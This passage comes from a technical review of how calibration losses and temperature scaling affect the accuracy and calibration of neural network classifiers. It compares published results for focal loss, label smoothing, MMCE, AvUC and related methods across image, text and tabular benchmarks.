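Berta and colleagues turned this into a general procedure in 2025. Calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different epochs, so they choose the epoch with the lowest refinement error, which they estimate by the validation loss after temperature scaling. They then apply the temperature fitted at that epoch. Training only has to separate the classes well, because temperature scaling corrects the confidence afterwards.

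The tests covered two image networks and three datasets, with ten runs for each combination. Applying temperature scaling to the model from the epoch with the lowest ordinary validation loss lowered test loss, and choosing the epoch by the new criterion lowered it further. Choosing the epoch by validation accuracy was less reliable.

They also tried three methods on 196 tabular datasets. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, the new criterion lowered test loss in most cases and often gave better accuracy than stopping on the ordinary loss. On small or easy datasets, the results were unclear, because a small validation set gives a noisy estimate of refinement error.

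Stopping early doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) tracked VGG16, a 16-layer network, as it learned to classify images of breast tissue. As the network overfitted, its validation accuracy stayed constant and its refinement error stayed fairly flat. The whole rise in validation loss came from calibration error. Stopping at the lowest loss would have lost little or no accuracy there, unlike in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

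### Frontiers over checkpoints

A Pareto front contains the options that no other option beats on one measure without being worse on the other. The 2023 experiments also included one for the accuracy and calibration of VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with a checkpoint every ten epochs up to epoch 250, averaged over four runs. Several checkpoints were on the front, so none was best for both.

That front compares uncorrected checkpoints, so it probably exaggerates the trade-off a practitioner faces. Giving each checkpoint its own temperature would reduce its calibration error without changing its accuracy. In Gruber's results, temperature scaling lowered the NLL of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 from 0.338 to 0.246, while accuracy stayed at 93.3%. If temperature scaling removed all the calibration error, only the most accurate checkpoint would remain on the front.

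*Socrates Loss* (2026) recommends plotting error rate against ECE for every epoch and choosing the point closest to the origin. This avoids the collapse that comes from using ECE alone. In the worked example, the distances from the origin are 25 for A, 90 for B and 20 for C, so the rule chooses C. Among Mukhoti's cross-entropy checkpoints, it would choose the fully trained network, at a distance of 6.6, over the one with the lowest ECE, at 7.5. However, the rule gives a point of ECE the same weight as a point of error, although ECE is usually much easier to reduce after training.

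Liu, Li and colleagues instead limit the loss of validation accuracy. They keep only the checkpoints within half a point of the best validation accuracy, then choose among them by NLL and classwise calibration error. In 360 runs on two datasets, this improved test calibration slightly and lowered NLL by 0.03 on average. Mean accuracy rose by 0.2 points, though the confidence interval included zero. Checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ in calibration, and choosing the better calibrated one sacrifices little accuracy on average. But the test images came from a different style, and accuracy on them fell by at least a point in 14% of all 540 runs, a total that includes runs on the dataset used to develop the rule.

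### How a calibration loss can raise accuracy

Most calibration losses are also regularisers, which limit how closely a network fits its training examples. This lowers the network's confidence, but it can also improve accuracy on new data by keeping the network from learning quirks of the training set.

Focal loss can also help accuracy by directing training towards examples the network hasn't yet learned. Suppose a batch has 95 examples with a true-class probability of 98% and five with a probability of 30%. Under cross-entropy, the 95 easy examples account for about 35% of the total gradient on the true-class logits. Under focal loss with γ = 3, they account for almost none of it. This helps if the network can learn something useful from the five hard examples, but it could do harm if they are mislabelled.

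In Mukhoti's results, focal loss raised the accuracy of DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network, on CIFAR-100 from 75.5% to 77.3%. The share of images whose true class was among the top five guesses rose from 91.3% to 94.5%. For a ResNet-50, accuracy barely changed, but the top-five share still rose from 93.8% to 94.4%. Temperature scaling couldn't have produced these gains. However, training a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet with the Brier score instead of cross-entropy lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 46.8%.

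Berta's analysis of logistic regression on two Gaussian clouds helps explain why the results vary. The model's error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a measures how well the weight vector's direction matches the ideal one. With a = 2, the error rate is 16%. Refinement error also depends only on a, and calibration error is zero when the weight vector's length equals a. Regularisation changes both the length and the direction, and the strength that gives the best length generally doesn't give the best direction.

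If regularisation is weaker than both the strength that is best for calibration and the strength that is best for accuracy, increasing it improves both calibration and accuracy. Between those two strengths, increasing it improves one and worsens the other, and above the higher strength it worsens both. A calibration loss is therefore more likely to raise accuracy when the network started with too little regularisation.

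Whether calibration or accuracy is best with stronger regularization depends on the data. When most features are about equally informative, it is usually calibration, so tuning for calibration lowers accuracy somewhat. Berta and colleagues see the same pattern in image classification, and it fits Guo's finding that ECE kept falling as weight decay rose past the best setting for accuracy. When a few informative features are hidden among many poor ones, the regularization strength that is best for calibration is too weak for the best accuracy.

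In either case, a practitioner can choose the strength that minimises refinement error and correct the confidence afterwards. In one example from the analysis, this lowered cross-entropy by 2% compared with choosing the strength that minimises total loss. Where the two optimal strengths were far apart, the reduction reached 25%.

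## How much accuracy have these losses cost in experiments?

In most published comparisons, replacing cross-entropy with a calibration loss raises or lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point, and often lowers ECE by several points. Accuracy drops more when the loss is too strong for the network or when training fails. The results below are for networks without temperature scaling, which could have lowered the cross-entropy networks' ECE without changing their accuracy.

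### Eleven combinations of network and dataset

In their 2020 paper on focal loss, Mukhoti and colleagues tested cross-entropy and several calibration losses on eleven combinations of dataset and network. Nine used images and two used text. Each cell gives the test error in percent, followed by the ECE in points:

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Brier score | MMCE | Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | Focal loss, per-example rule |
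|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 23.3 / 17.5 | 23.4 / 6.5 | 23.2 / 15.3 | 23.4 / 7.8 | 23.2 / 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 22.7 / 19.1 | 25.1 / 7.9 | 23.1 / 19.1 | 23.4 / 11.0 | 22.5 / 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 20.7 / 15.3 | 20.6 / 4.3 | 20.7 / 13.2 | 21.2 / 4.8 | 20.1 / 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 24.5 / 21.0 | 23.8 / 5.2 | 24.0 / 19.1 | 24.1 / 12.9 | 22.7 / 3.7 |
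| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5.0 / 4.4 | 5.0 / 1.8 | 5.0 / 4.6 | 5.3 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.9 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.6 | 5.4 / 5.1 | 5.5 / 2.1 | 5.4 / 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 3.9 / 3.2 | 4.1 / 1.3 | 3.9 / 3.3 | 4.2 / 4.3 | 4.0 / 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 5.0 / 4.5 | 5.1 / 1.5 | 5.4 / 5.1 | 5.1 / 1.9 | 5.5 / 1.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 49.8 / 15.3 | 53.2 / 4.4 | 51.3 / 13.0 | 47.1 / 15.2 | 49.1 / 1.8 |
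| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 26.7 / 17.9 | 27.1 / 13.6 | 27.2 / 15.5 | 26.0 / 4.8 | 28.0 / 6.9 |
| SST film reviews, Tree-LSTM | 12.9 / 7.4 | 12.9 / 9.0 | 11.9 / 5.0 | 13.2 / 4.8 | 12.8 / 9.2 |
| Average change from cross-entropy | | +0.6 / −6.5 | +0.2 / −1.1 | −0.1 / −5.2 | −0.1 / −7.8 |

Focal loss with the per-example rule reduced ECE the most and did not lower accuracy on average. It lowered the error of all four CIFAR-100 networks, by more than 0.6 points for DenseNet-121 and by at most 0.6 for the others. But on 20 Newsgroups it raised the error by 1.3 points, and focal loss with a constant γ of 3 raised it by 2.6.

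On the SST film reviews, the constant γ of 3 lowered error from 12.9% to 12.2% but more than doubled ECE, which is the reverse of losing accuracy to gain calibration.

Label smoothing's average is misleading because it depends on one result. Smoothing lowered error by 2.7 points on Tiny ImageNet but raised it slightly on eight of the other ten combinations. ECE on Tiny ImageNet hardly changed. The cross-entropy network needed a temperature of 1.4 and the smoothed one 0.7, so smoothing had replaced overconfidence with about the same amount of underconfidence.

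On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy had the lowest error of the six losses (counting focal loss with γ = 3 as the sixth) on all four networks, but the average gap was only 0.3 points. If all six losses were equally accurate, cross-entropy would come first on every network only about once in 1,300 tries. This suggests that the other losses cause a small but real drop in accuracy. Part of the drop may come from training settings, such as the learning rate, that were probably developed for cross-entropy.

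### The accuracy cost of calibration penalties

Kumar and colleagues introduced MMCE in 2018 and reported a modest increase in accuracy along with better calibration. They tested it on seven datasets of images, text and phone sensor readings. The baselines were publicly available models with their best-performing regularisers, and Kumar and colleagues left the other training settings unchanged.

Later comparisons by other groups mostly found a small loss of accuracy instead. In Mukhoti's experiments, MMCE raised error in eight of the eleven combinations. Karandikar and colleagues trained each network ten times and found that adding MMCE to cross-entropy lowered accuracy on all three of their datasets, by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on ImageNet. The effect on calibration varied between groups. Calibration error fell from 9.1 points to 4.8 in Karandikar's CIFAR-100 networks,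 but didn't fall in Mukhoti's ResNet-110.

The effect on accuracy of AvUC, the penalty that rewards certainty when the network is right, also varies. In Krishnan and Tickoo's experiments, Bayesian networks trained with AvUC remained about as accurate as an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. When Karandikar and colleagues added AvUC to cross-entropy in ordinary networks, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 76.2% on CIFAR-100 but barely changed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

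Karandikar and colleagues state that their own penalties, soft-binned ECE and soft AvUC, cost less than 1% in accuracy. This holds for the best-calibrated combination on each dataset:

| Dataset | Best-calibrated loss | Accuracy | Accuracy with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss with soft AvUC | 78.1% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal loss with soft-binned ECE | 95.1% | 95.5% |
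| ImageNet | Cross-entropy with soft AvUC | 75.6% | 75.8% |

With ten runs for each loss, these differences are three to six standard errors, so the drop in accuracy, though small, is unlikely to be due to chance.

"Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks" reports an accuracy drop of less than 1%, but some of the combinations it tested had larger drops. Adding soft-binned ECE to cross-entropy lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 78.7% to 77.7% on CIFAR-100. Adding soft AvUC to a squared-error loss lowered it from 95.0% to 92.0% on CIFAR-10. The reported drop also depends partly on how the results were selected. The main comparison uses the runs with the lowest ECE among those within 1% of the best accuracy, so it will tend to show a drop below 1% whenever some setting meets that rule.

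The evidence on MDCA, which compares average predictions with label frequencies class by class, comes from a 2026 comparison by Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, whose lead author also introduced the penalty. They combined MDCA with focal loss and trained a ResNet-50 three times. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 73.5% and ECE from 6.0 points to 5.7. On a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 46.2% and ECE from 21.7 points to 11.3. They didn't test focal loss alone, so it's unclear how much of either change came from MDCA.

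### Training the features separately

The 2026 comparison also includes an experiment that helps explain where the accuracy is lost. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues first trained a network's features with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. They then froze the features and trained only a classifier on top of them, using each calibration loss in turn. The CIFAR-100 accuracies were:

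| Loss | Whole network trained with the loss | Classifier trained on frozen features |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.9% | 76.1% |
| Label smoothing | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| Margin-based smoothing | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| Focal loss with MDCA | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| MMCE | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| AdaFocal | 68.5% | 76.2% |

Accuracy varied by more than seven points when the loss trained the whole network, but by just over one point with frozen features. AdaFocal, which adjusts γ using validation data, was the least accurate in the first setting and the most accurate in the second, although it beat cross-entropy by only 0.1 points. This suggests that calibration losses affect accuracy mainly by changing which features the network learns, and much less by changing how the last layer uses them. Practitioners who already have good features may therefore be able to use a calibration loss with little effect on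 accuracy.

Logit normalisation, which fixes the length of the logit vector during training, was an exception. It reached only 72.1% even with frozen features.

### Socrates Loss and two-phase training

*Socrates Loss* compares losses that stay the same throughout training with methods that switch losses partway. It also proposes a new loss, which adds an "unknown" class to the network's outputs:

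−(1 − p)^γ · [t · log p + β · (1 − t) · log u]

Here p is the probability of the true class and u is the probability of the unknown class. The weight β is the gap between the most likely wrong class and the unknown class, or zero if the unknown class is more likely. The target t starts at 1 and moves a little towards p after each epoch. If the network keeps giving the true class a low probability, t falls and the second term raises u. Otherwise the loss behaves like focal loss.

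The experiments used five random seeds and 300 epochs. The main results for networks trained from scratch were:

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy: accuracy | ECE | Socrates Loss: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 88.5% | 9.1 | 88.4% | 4.4 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 97.2% | 1.6 | 97.3% | 2.5 |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 78.3% | 7.3 | 77.7% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.1% | 13.2 | 71.3% | 3.5 |
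| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 77.8% | 10.2 | 77.4% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 49.0% | 16.4 | 49.1% | 4.1 |

The paper describes the new loss as improving calibration without compromising accuracy, which is nearly right. Three networks lost 0.4 to 0.8 points of accuracy, while their ECE fell by 6 to 10 points. No other network lost more than 0.1 points of accuracy. Given the variation between seeds, only VGG-16's drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 is clearly more than chance.

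The paper also concludes that two-phase methods classify better but calibrate worse than single losses, though its results support this for only one of the two methods it tested. CCL-SC, which adds a contrastive loss partway through training, had the highest accuracy on two CIFAR-100 networks, at 72.4% and 77.9%, but ECEs of 11.9 and 10.4 points. Self-adaptive training, which starts replacing the labels with the network's own predictions after some epochs, reached only 66.1% on VGG-16, six points below cross-entropy. With both methods, the loss jumped when training switched phases, and ECE was unstable.

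Each two-phase method also failed completely on one dataset. CCL-SC had an accuracy of 19.6% on SVHN in every run, presumably because it always predicted the most common digit. Its ECE there was 0.6 points, the lowest of any loss in the comparison, so it was well calibrated but useless as a classifier.

### Changes in accuracy and ECE compared

The table below shows the changes in accuracy and ECE relative to cross-entropy in the same study. Karandikar and colleagues averaged squared gaps, so their ECE changes are only roughly comparable with the others.

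| Study | Dataset and network | Loss | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Average of eleven | Focal loss, per-example rule | +0.1 | −7.8 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Average of eleven | Label smoothing | +0.1 | −5.2 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Average of eleven | MMCE | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Karandikar and colleagues | CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | Focal loss with soft AvUC | −0.6 | −7.5 |
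| Karandikar and colleagues | CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | MMCE | −1.5 | −4.3 |
| Karandikar and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Soft-binned ECE | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| Hebbalaguppe and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Margin-based smoothing | +2.0 | −1.2 |
| Hebbalaguppe and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Label smoothing | +0.8 | +5.1 |
| Hebbalaguppe and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | MMCE | −1.2 | +2.7 |
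| *Socrates Loss* | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | Socrates Loss | −0.8 | −9.7 |
| *Socrates Loss* | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | Focal loss | −0.1 | −5.7 |

In these results, the loss of accuracy was not proportional to the improvement in calibration. Some of the largest improvements in ECE came with almost no loss of accuracy, while soft-binned ECE on ImageNet reduced accuracy by more than a point and improved ECE by less than a point. Label smoothing and MMCE lowered ECE in one study but raised it in another.

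### How the cost grows with the strength of the loss

Varying the strength of one loss while keeping everything else the same gives a clearer picture of the trade-off. *Socrates Loss* includes such a test for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, with γ from 0 to 4 and five seeds for each value. These are the validation results at two points in training:

| γ | Accuracy, epoch 100 | ECE, epoch 100 | Accuracy, epoch 300 | ECE, epoch 300 |
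|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9% | 5.2 | 72.6% | 11.9 |
| 1 | 64.5% | 1.8 | 72.1% | 6.9 |
| 2 | 63.8% | 5.1 | 71.7% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 8.7 | 71.5% | 5.5 |
| 4 | 62.7% | 12.8 | 70.9% | 9.4 |

Final accuracy falls with every increase in γ. Raising γ from 0 to 2 lowers accuracy by 0.9 points and ECE by 8.5 points. Raising it from 2 to 4 lowers accuracy by another 0.8 points and makes calibration worse, because the network becomes increasingly underconfident. Increasing γ therefore trades accuracy for better calibration only up to a value of about 2.

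The best γ also depends on how long the network trains. ECE was lowest with γ = 0 at epoch 50, with γ = 1 at epoch 100 and with γ = 2 at epoch 300. Overconfidence grows during training, so a larger γ is needed to offset it later. A γ chosen in a short trial run could be too small for the full run.

Part of the drop in accuracy seems to come from slower learning. The accuracy gap between γ = 0 and γ = 4 shrank from 2.5 points at epoch 50 to 1.7 at epoch 300, but it had stopped shrinking by then.

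A test on image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, gave a similar curve. *Boundary-weighted logit consistency improves calibration of segmentation networks* (2023) varied the weight of a penalty on inconsistent logits, using two medical datasets with few training images. Accuracy here is the Dice score, which measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap:

| Weight | NCI: Dice | ECE | ACDC: Dice | ECE |
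|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 24 | 76 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 66 | 24 | 75 | 17 |
| 1 | 65 | 18 | 75 | 13 |
| 10 | 63 | 13 | 70 | 16 |

On each dataset, a weight of 1 lowered Dice by 1 point and ECE by 6 or 7 points. A weight of 10 lowered Dice by 3 points on the first dataset and 6 on the second, where it also raised ECE again.

On an easy task, the strength of a calibration loss may hardly affect accuracy. *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration* (2020) varied the weights of two penalties on MNIST, one by a factor of 10 and the other by a factor of 60, and accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.1%. Errors were so rare, though, that even this small difference meant the least accurate setting made about two-thirds more errors than the most accurate one.

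A stronger penalty doesn't always lower confidence. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022) added a penalty on the gap between confidence and accuracy to other calibration losses, and varied its weight from 0.1 to 50 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The numbers of predictions above 95% and above 99% confidence rose steadily with the weight, and ECE was lowest at a weight of 10. The paper suggests that the penalty pushed confidence up while the other losses held it down. This fits how such penalties act on examples the network already classifies correctly, where they pull confidence towards 100%.

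### Random variation

Many of the reported differences in accuracy are no larger than the differences between repeated runs. Karandikar's standard errors imply that the accuracy of a single CIFAR-10 run typically varies by about 0.1 points with cross-entropy and 0.3 with focal loss. On CIFAR-100, the figures are about 0.4 and 0.3. Even if the two losses were equally accurate on average, single runs of each would therefore differ fairly often by up to 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on CIFAR-100.

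Mukhoti and colleagues give one accuracy figure for each network and loss. If their accuracies varied between training runs as much as Karandikar's, the per-example rule clearly changed accuracy in only one of their eight CIFAR networks, DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100. They computed their confidence intervals for ECE by resampling the test images, which can't capture variation between training runs.

Another problem with the text datasets is their small test sets. In the versions Kumar and colleagues describe, 20 Newsgroups has 3,999 test documents and SST has 1,821 test reviews. Focal loss's extra error of 1.3 points on 20 Newsgroups amounts to 52 documents, and MMCE's gain of one point on SST amounts to 18 reviews.

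### How researchers choose the strength

Researchers have used quite different rules to choose the weight of a penalty, and the rule partly determines the accuracy cost they report:

- *Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* (2025) picks the weights with the lowest ECE, subject to a limit on lost validation accuracy. It then raises the calibration weight by 20% if ECE is above 5 points after ten epochs, and lowers it by 20% if ECE is below 2.
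- *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) keeps adjusting its penalty weights on validation data as training goes on.
- *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) sets the weight to the ratio of the cross-entropy to the penalty, raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, which worked well in its tests, the weighted penalty is always as large as the cross-entropy, so the weight rises as the penalty shrinks.

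The γ test on VGG-16 shows how much the rule for choosing γ can matter. Choosing the most accurate setting gives γ = 0, at which the loss has no effect and the ECE is 11.9 points. Choosing the lowest ECE gives γ = 2, which removes most of the calibration error but lowers accuracy by 0.9 points. A limit of one point on lost accuracy would allow γ = 2, but a limit of half a point would rule out every value except 0.

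### Baselines and unequal tuning

The benefit of a calibration loss also depends on the cross-entropy network it is compared with. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the cross-entropy baseline had an ECE of 17.5 points in Mukhoti's experiments, 12.6 in Bohdal's and 6.0 in Hebbalaguppe's. Hebbalaguppe's baseline had little overconfidence to remove. This may be why label smoothing raised ECE in that experiment but more than halved it on the version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, where the baseline's ECE was 21.7 points.

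Nearly all of these comparisons come from researchers testing a loss of their own, which they often tune more thoroughly than its competitors. *Socrates Loss* tried 32 combinations of settings for its new loss, six for focal loss and two for the Brier score. Its VGG-16 trained with the Brier score reached only 53.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, 18 points below cross-entropy. In Mukhoti's experiments, the Brier score lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points on any network. The 18-point gap is therefore more likely due to unsuitable training settings than to the Brier score itself.

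Unequal settings also explain much of the new loss's advantage over focal loss on that network. The new loss had a test ECE of 3.5 points with γ = 2, while focal loss had 7.5 points with γ = 1. With γ = 1, the new loss had a validation ECE of 6.9 points, close to focal loss's result. The paper also reports training with the target t fixed at 1, which removes the unknown-class term and leaves focal loss with an unused extra class. ECE fluctuated more during training, but final accuracy and ECE were almost the same as with the full loss, so the focal factor evidently accounts for most of the new loss's effect on this network.

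In some published tables, the compared networks also appear to differ in more than the loss. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues report 47.6% accuracy for cross-entropy alone and 45.4% with temperature scaling, so the two figures must come from different networks or different evaluations. A two-point gap in that table can therefore arise without a change in the training loss, and most of the accuracy differences between the calibration losses and cross-entropy in the table are smaller.

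## What do the losses add once temperature scaling is applied?

Temperature scaling can't change a network's accuracy, so the natural baseline for a calibration loss is cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling. Compared with that baseline, the losses keep little of their advantage in ECE, and some do worse. Any lasting benefit has to come mainly from refinement, because a network that separates right answers from wrong ones poorly will still do so after rescaling.

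### How much of the advantage survives

In Mukhoti's 2020 experiments, focal loss with the per-example rule had an average ECE of 4.0 points over the eleven combinations of network and dataset, compared with 11.8 for cross-entropy. After temperature scaling, the averages were 1.7 and 2.7, so the advantage shrank from 7.8 points to about 1. More than half of the remaining advantage came from two networks, the ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet and the DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing's average ECE was 5.2 points lower than cross-entropy's before temperature scaling and about a point higher afterward.

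Minderer and colleagues gave a general reason in 2021 for comparing networks after scaling, which is that simple over- or underconfidence accounts for much miscalibration and can hide more lasting differences between networks. It can come from incidental factors such as the length of training. Before scaling, their vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and BiT networks overlapped when plotted by accuracy and ECE. After scaling, the families separated clearly, and the newest architectures were still better calibrated than older ones.

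### Why a restrained network can be harder to correct

Also in 2021, Wang, Feng and Zhang argued in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* that losses which hold confidence down leave less for a later correction to improve. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups. Besides cross-entropy, they used label smoothing, focal loss and an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the logits. Each cell gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling:

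| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.0 / 0.7 | 1.8 / 1.4 | 1.9 / 1.2 | 1.0 / 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4 / 1.0 | 2.7 / 2.5 | 2.9 / 2.7 | 3.0 / 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.5 / 1.4 | 2.3 / 1.4 | 8.1 / 3.9 | 2.3 / 2.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.8 / 3.1 | 5.9 / 5.2 | 13.3 / 2.7 | 3.8 / 3.8 |

Cross-entropy had the highest ECE on every dataset before scaling and the lowest on three of the four afterwards, although it only just beat label smoothing on CIFAR-100.

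The comparison somewhat favours cross-entropy because Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each loss by its ECE on the test data before temperature scaling. That strength is rarely the best one for a network that will be rescaled. A weaker setting might have matched cross-entropy after scaling. It might also have reduced focal loss's drop in accuracy, which was 4 points on CIFAR-100 and 14 on 20 Newsgroups.

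They argue that restraining the logits hides how hard each example is. For each training image, they recorded the epoch from which the network always classified it correctly, and took a later epoch as a sign of a harder image. With cross-entropy, the largest logit varied widely between images learned early and late. Label smoothing and the L1 penalty kept it within a narrow range for nearly all images.

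A two-class example shows why this matters for a single temperature. Suppose half the predictions are easy and right 99% of the time, and half are hard and right 65% of the time. A cross-entropy network has logits that are exactly twice too large, while a smoothed network has moved the two groups closer together:

| Network | Confidence, easy half | Confidence, hard half | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
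| Cross-entropy | 99.99% | 77.5% | 6.8 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 99% | 65% | 0 |
| Smoothed | 92% | 72% | 7.0 |
| Smoothed, T = 0.83 | 94.9% | 75.6% | 7.4 |

The smoothed network is underconfident on the easy half of the examples and overconfident on the hard half, so a single temperature can't correct both. The temperature that minimises NLL slightly raises the ECE. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where the smoothed network needed a temperature of 0.94 but stayed overconfident on its least certain predictions.

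In this example, however, the smoothed network still gives the two groups different confidences, so it hasn't lost any information, and a correction with two separate output levels would calibrate it perfectly. Wang and colleagues also tried histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data. It lowered label smoothing's ECE on CIFAR-10 to 0.9 points, close to cross-entropy's 0.7. Much of the difficulty there came from the limits of temperature scaling rather than from information lost through smoothing.

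They then tested inverse focal loss, which encourages confidence by giving extra weight to confident examples. Before temperature scaling, it mostly made the networks more overconfident. After scaling, it gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On SVHN cross-entropy was already good, and on 20 Newsgroups a weak focal loss was best, so neither restraining nor encouraging confidence helped on every dataset.

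### Weight decay and the top layers

Guo and colleagues found that weight decay lowers uncorrected ECE, but it can raise ECE after scaling. In *Calibration Bottleneck*, Wang and Zhang (2024) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with increasing weight decay. Uncorrected ECE fell and then rose, while ECE after scaling kept rising.

A higher ECE after scaling doesn't necessarily mean the final probabilities are worse. In the main CIFAR-100 comparison, where all results are after scaling, heavier weight decay raised ECE from 2.6 points to 4.6, but it also raised accuracy from 73.8% to 77.3% and lowered NLL from 0.99 to 0.92. The gain in refinement outweighed the added calibration error. Focal loss did well on both ECE (1.2) and NLL (0.92) in the same test, whereas label smoothing had an ECE of 4.4 and an NLL of 1.05.

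Wang and Zhang froze trained networks at successive layers and fitted a linear classifier to the features at each one to locate the problem. ECE after scaling fell through the lower layers and then rose sharply in the last few layers, where accuracy improved little. In the 18-layer ResNet, accuracy rose only 0.14 points from layer 15 to layer 17. They attribute the rise in ECE to the top layers discarding too much information about the input. Their estimates of the discarded information rise together with ECE, although that is only a correlation.

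They also tested a remedy that freezes the network's layers from the top down during training, so that the top layers train for the shortest time. On CIFAR-100 this gave an ECE of 0.9 points after scaling, an NLL of 0.86 and an accuracy of 75.5%. All three were better than with standard training, and the remedy doesn't change the loss.

### Eight losses before and after scaling

The broadest recent comparison is by Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*. They tested cross-entropy, six established calibration losses and their own new penalty, NeSCal, on eleven combinations of dataset and network, covering images, text and tabular data. For every loss, they chose the settings and checkpoint with the lowest validation NLL. Most results are averages over four runs.

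Each cell gives the test NLL before and after temperature scaling. Helena, Jannis and Covertype are tabular datasets with 100, 4 and 7 classes:

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Label smoothing | Margin-based smoothing | Soft AvUC | NeSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 / 0.186 | 0.182 / 0.181 | 0.229 / 0.219 | 0.223 / 0.221 | 0.207 / 0.186 | 0.184 / 0.170 |
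| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.197 / 0.158 | 0.157 / 0.157 | 0.184 / 0.183 | 0.179 / 0.171 | 0.209 / 0.164 | 0.175 / 0.157 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.878 / 0.849 | 0.846 / 0.845 | 0.897 / 0.895 | 0.861 / 0.856 | 0.876 / 0.848 | 0.803 / 0.794 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 0.879 / 0.807 | 0.768 / 0.768 | 0.839 / 0.837 | 0.821 / 0.817 | 0.869 / 0.821 | 0.776 / 0.761 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.470 / 1.442 | 1.496 / 1.495 | 1.482 / 1.456 | 1.429 / 1.421 | 1.440 / 1.407 | 1.413 / 1.410 |
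| Helena | 2.565 / 2.562 | 2.591 / 2.591 | 2.550 / 2.550 | 2.550 / 2.550 | 2.565 / 2.562 | 2.553 / 2.550 |
| Jannis | 0.713 / 0.712 | 0.796 / 0.758 | 0.717 / 0.716 | 0.713 / 0.712 | 0.714 / 0.711 | 0.707 / 0.704 |
| Covertype | 0.252 / 0.248 | 0.365 / 0.293 | 0.277 / 0.259 | 0.249 / 0.249 | 0.251 / 0.245 | 0.250 / 0.245 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.813 / 0.731 | 0.785 / 0.707 | 0.641 / 0.636 | 0.631 / 0.632 | 0.779 / 0.721 | 0.802 / 0.729 |

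Temperature scaling reversed several rankings. On both wide ResNets, label smoothing had a lower NLL than cross-entropy before scaling and a higher one afterwards. MMCE also had a higher NLL than cross-entropy on all five image networks after scaling. Focal loss kept a clear lead only on the CIFAR-100 wide ResNet and 20 Newsgroups. On the CIFAR-10 wide ResNet, its lead shrank from 0.040 to less than 0.001.

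On Covertype, a dataset for classifying forest types, cross-entropy had an ECE of only 1.1 points, so there was little overconfidence to remove. Focal loss raised ECE to 14.3 points and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Temperature scaling repaired much of the damage, but focal loss still had a higher NLL than cross-entropy (0.293 vs. 0.248). With seven classes, a single temperature can't exactly reverse focal loss's distortion. Horowitz and Gal tested only two constant values of γ, 2 and 3, and two versions that vary γ between examples, so a weaker focal loss might have done less harm.

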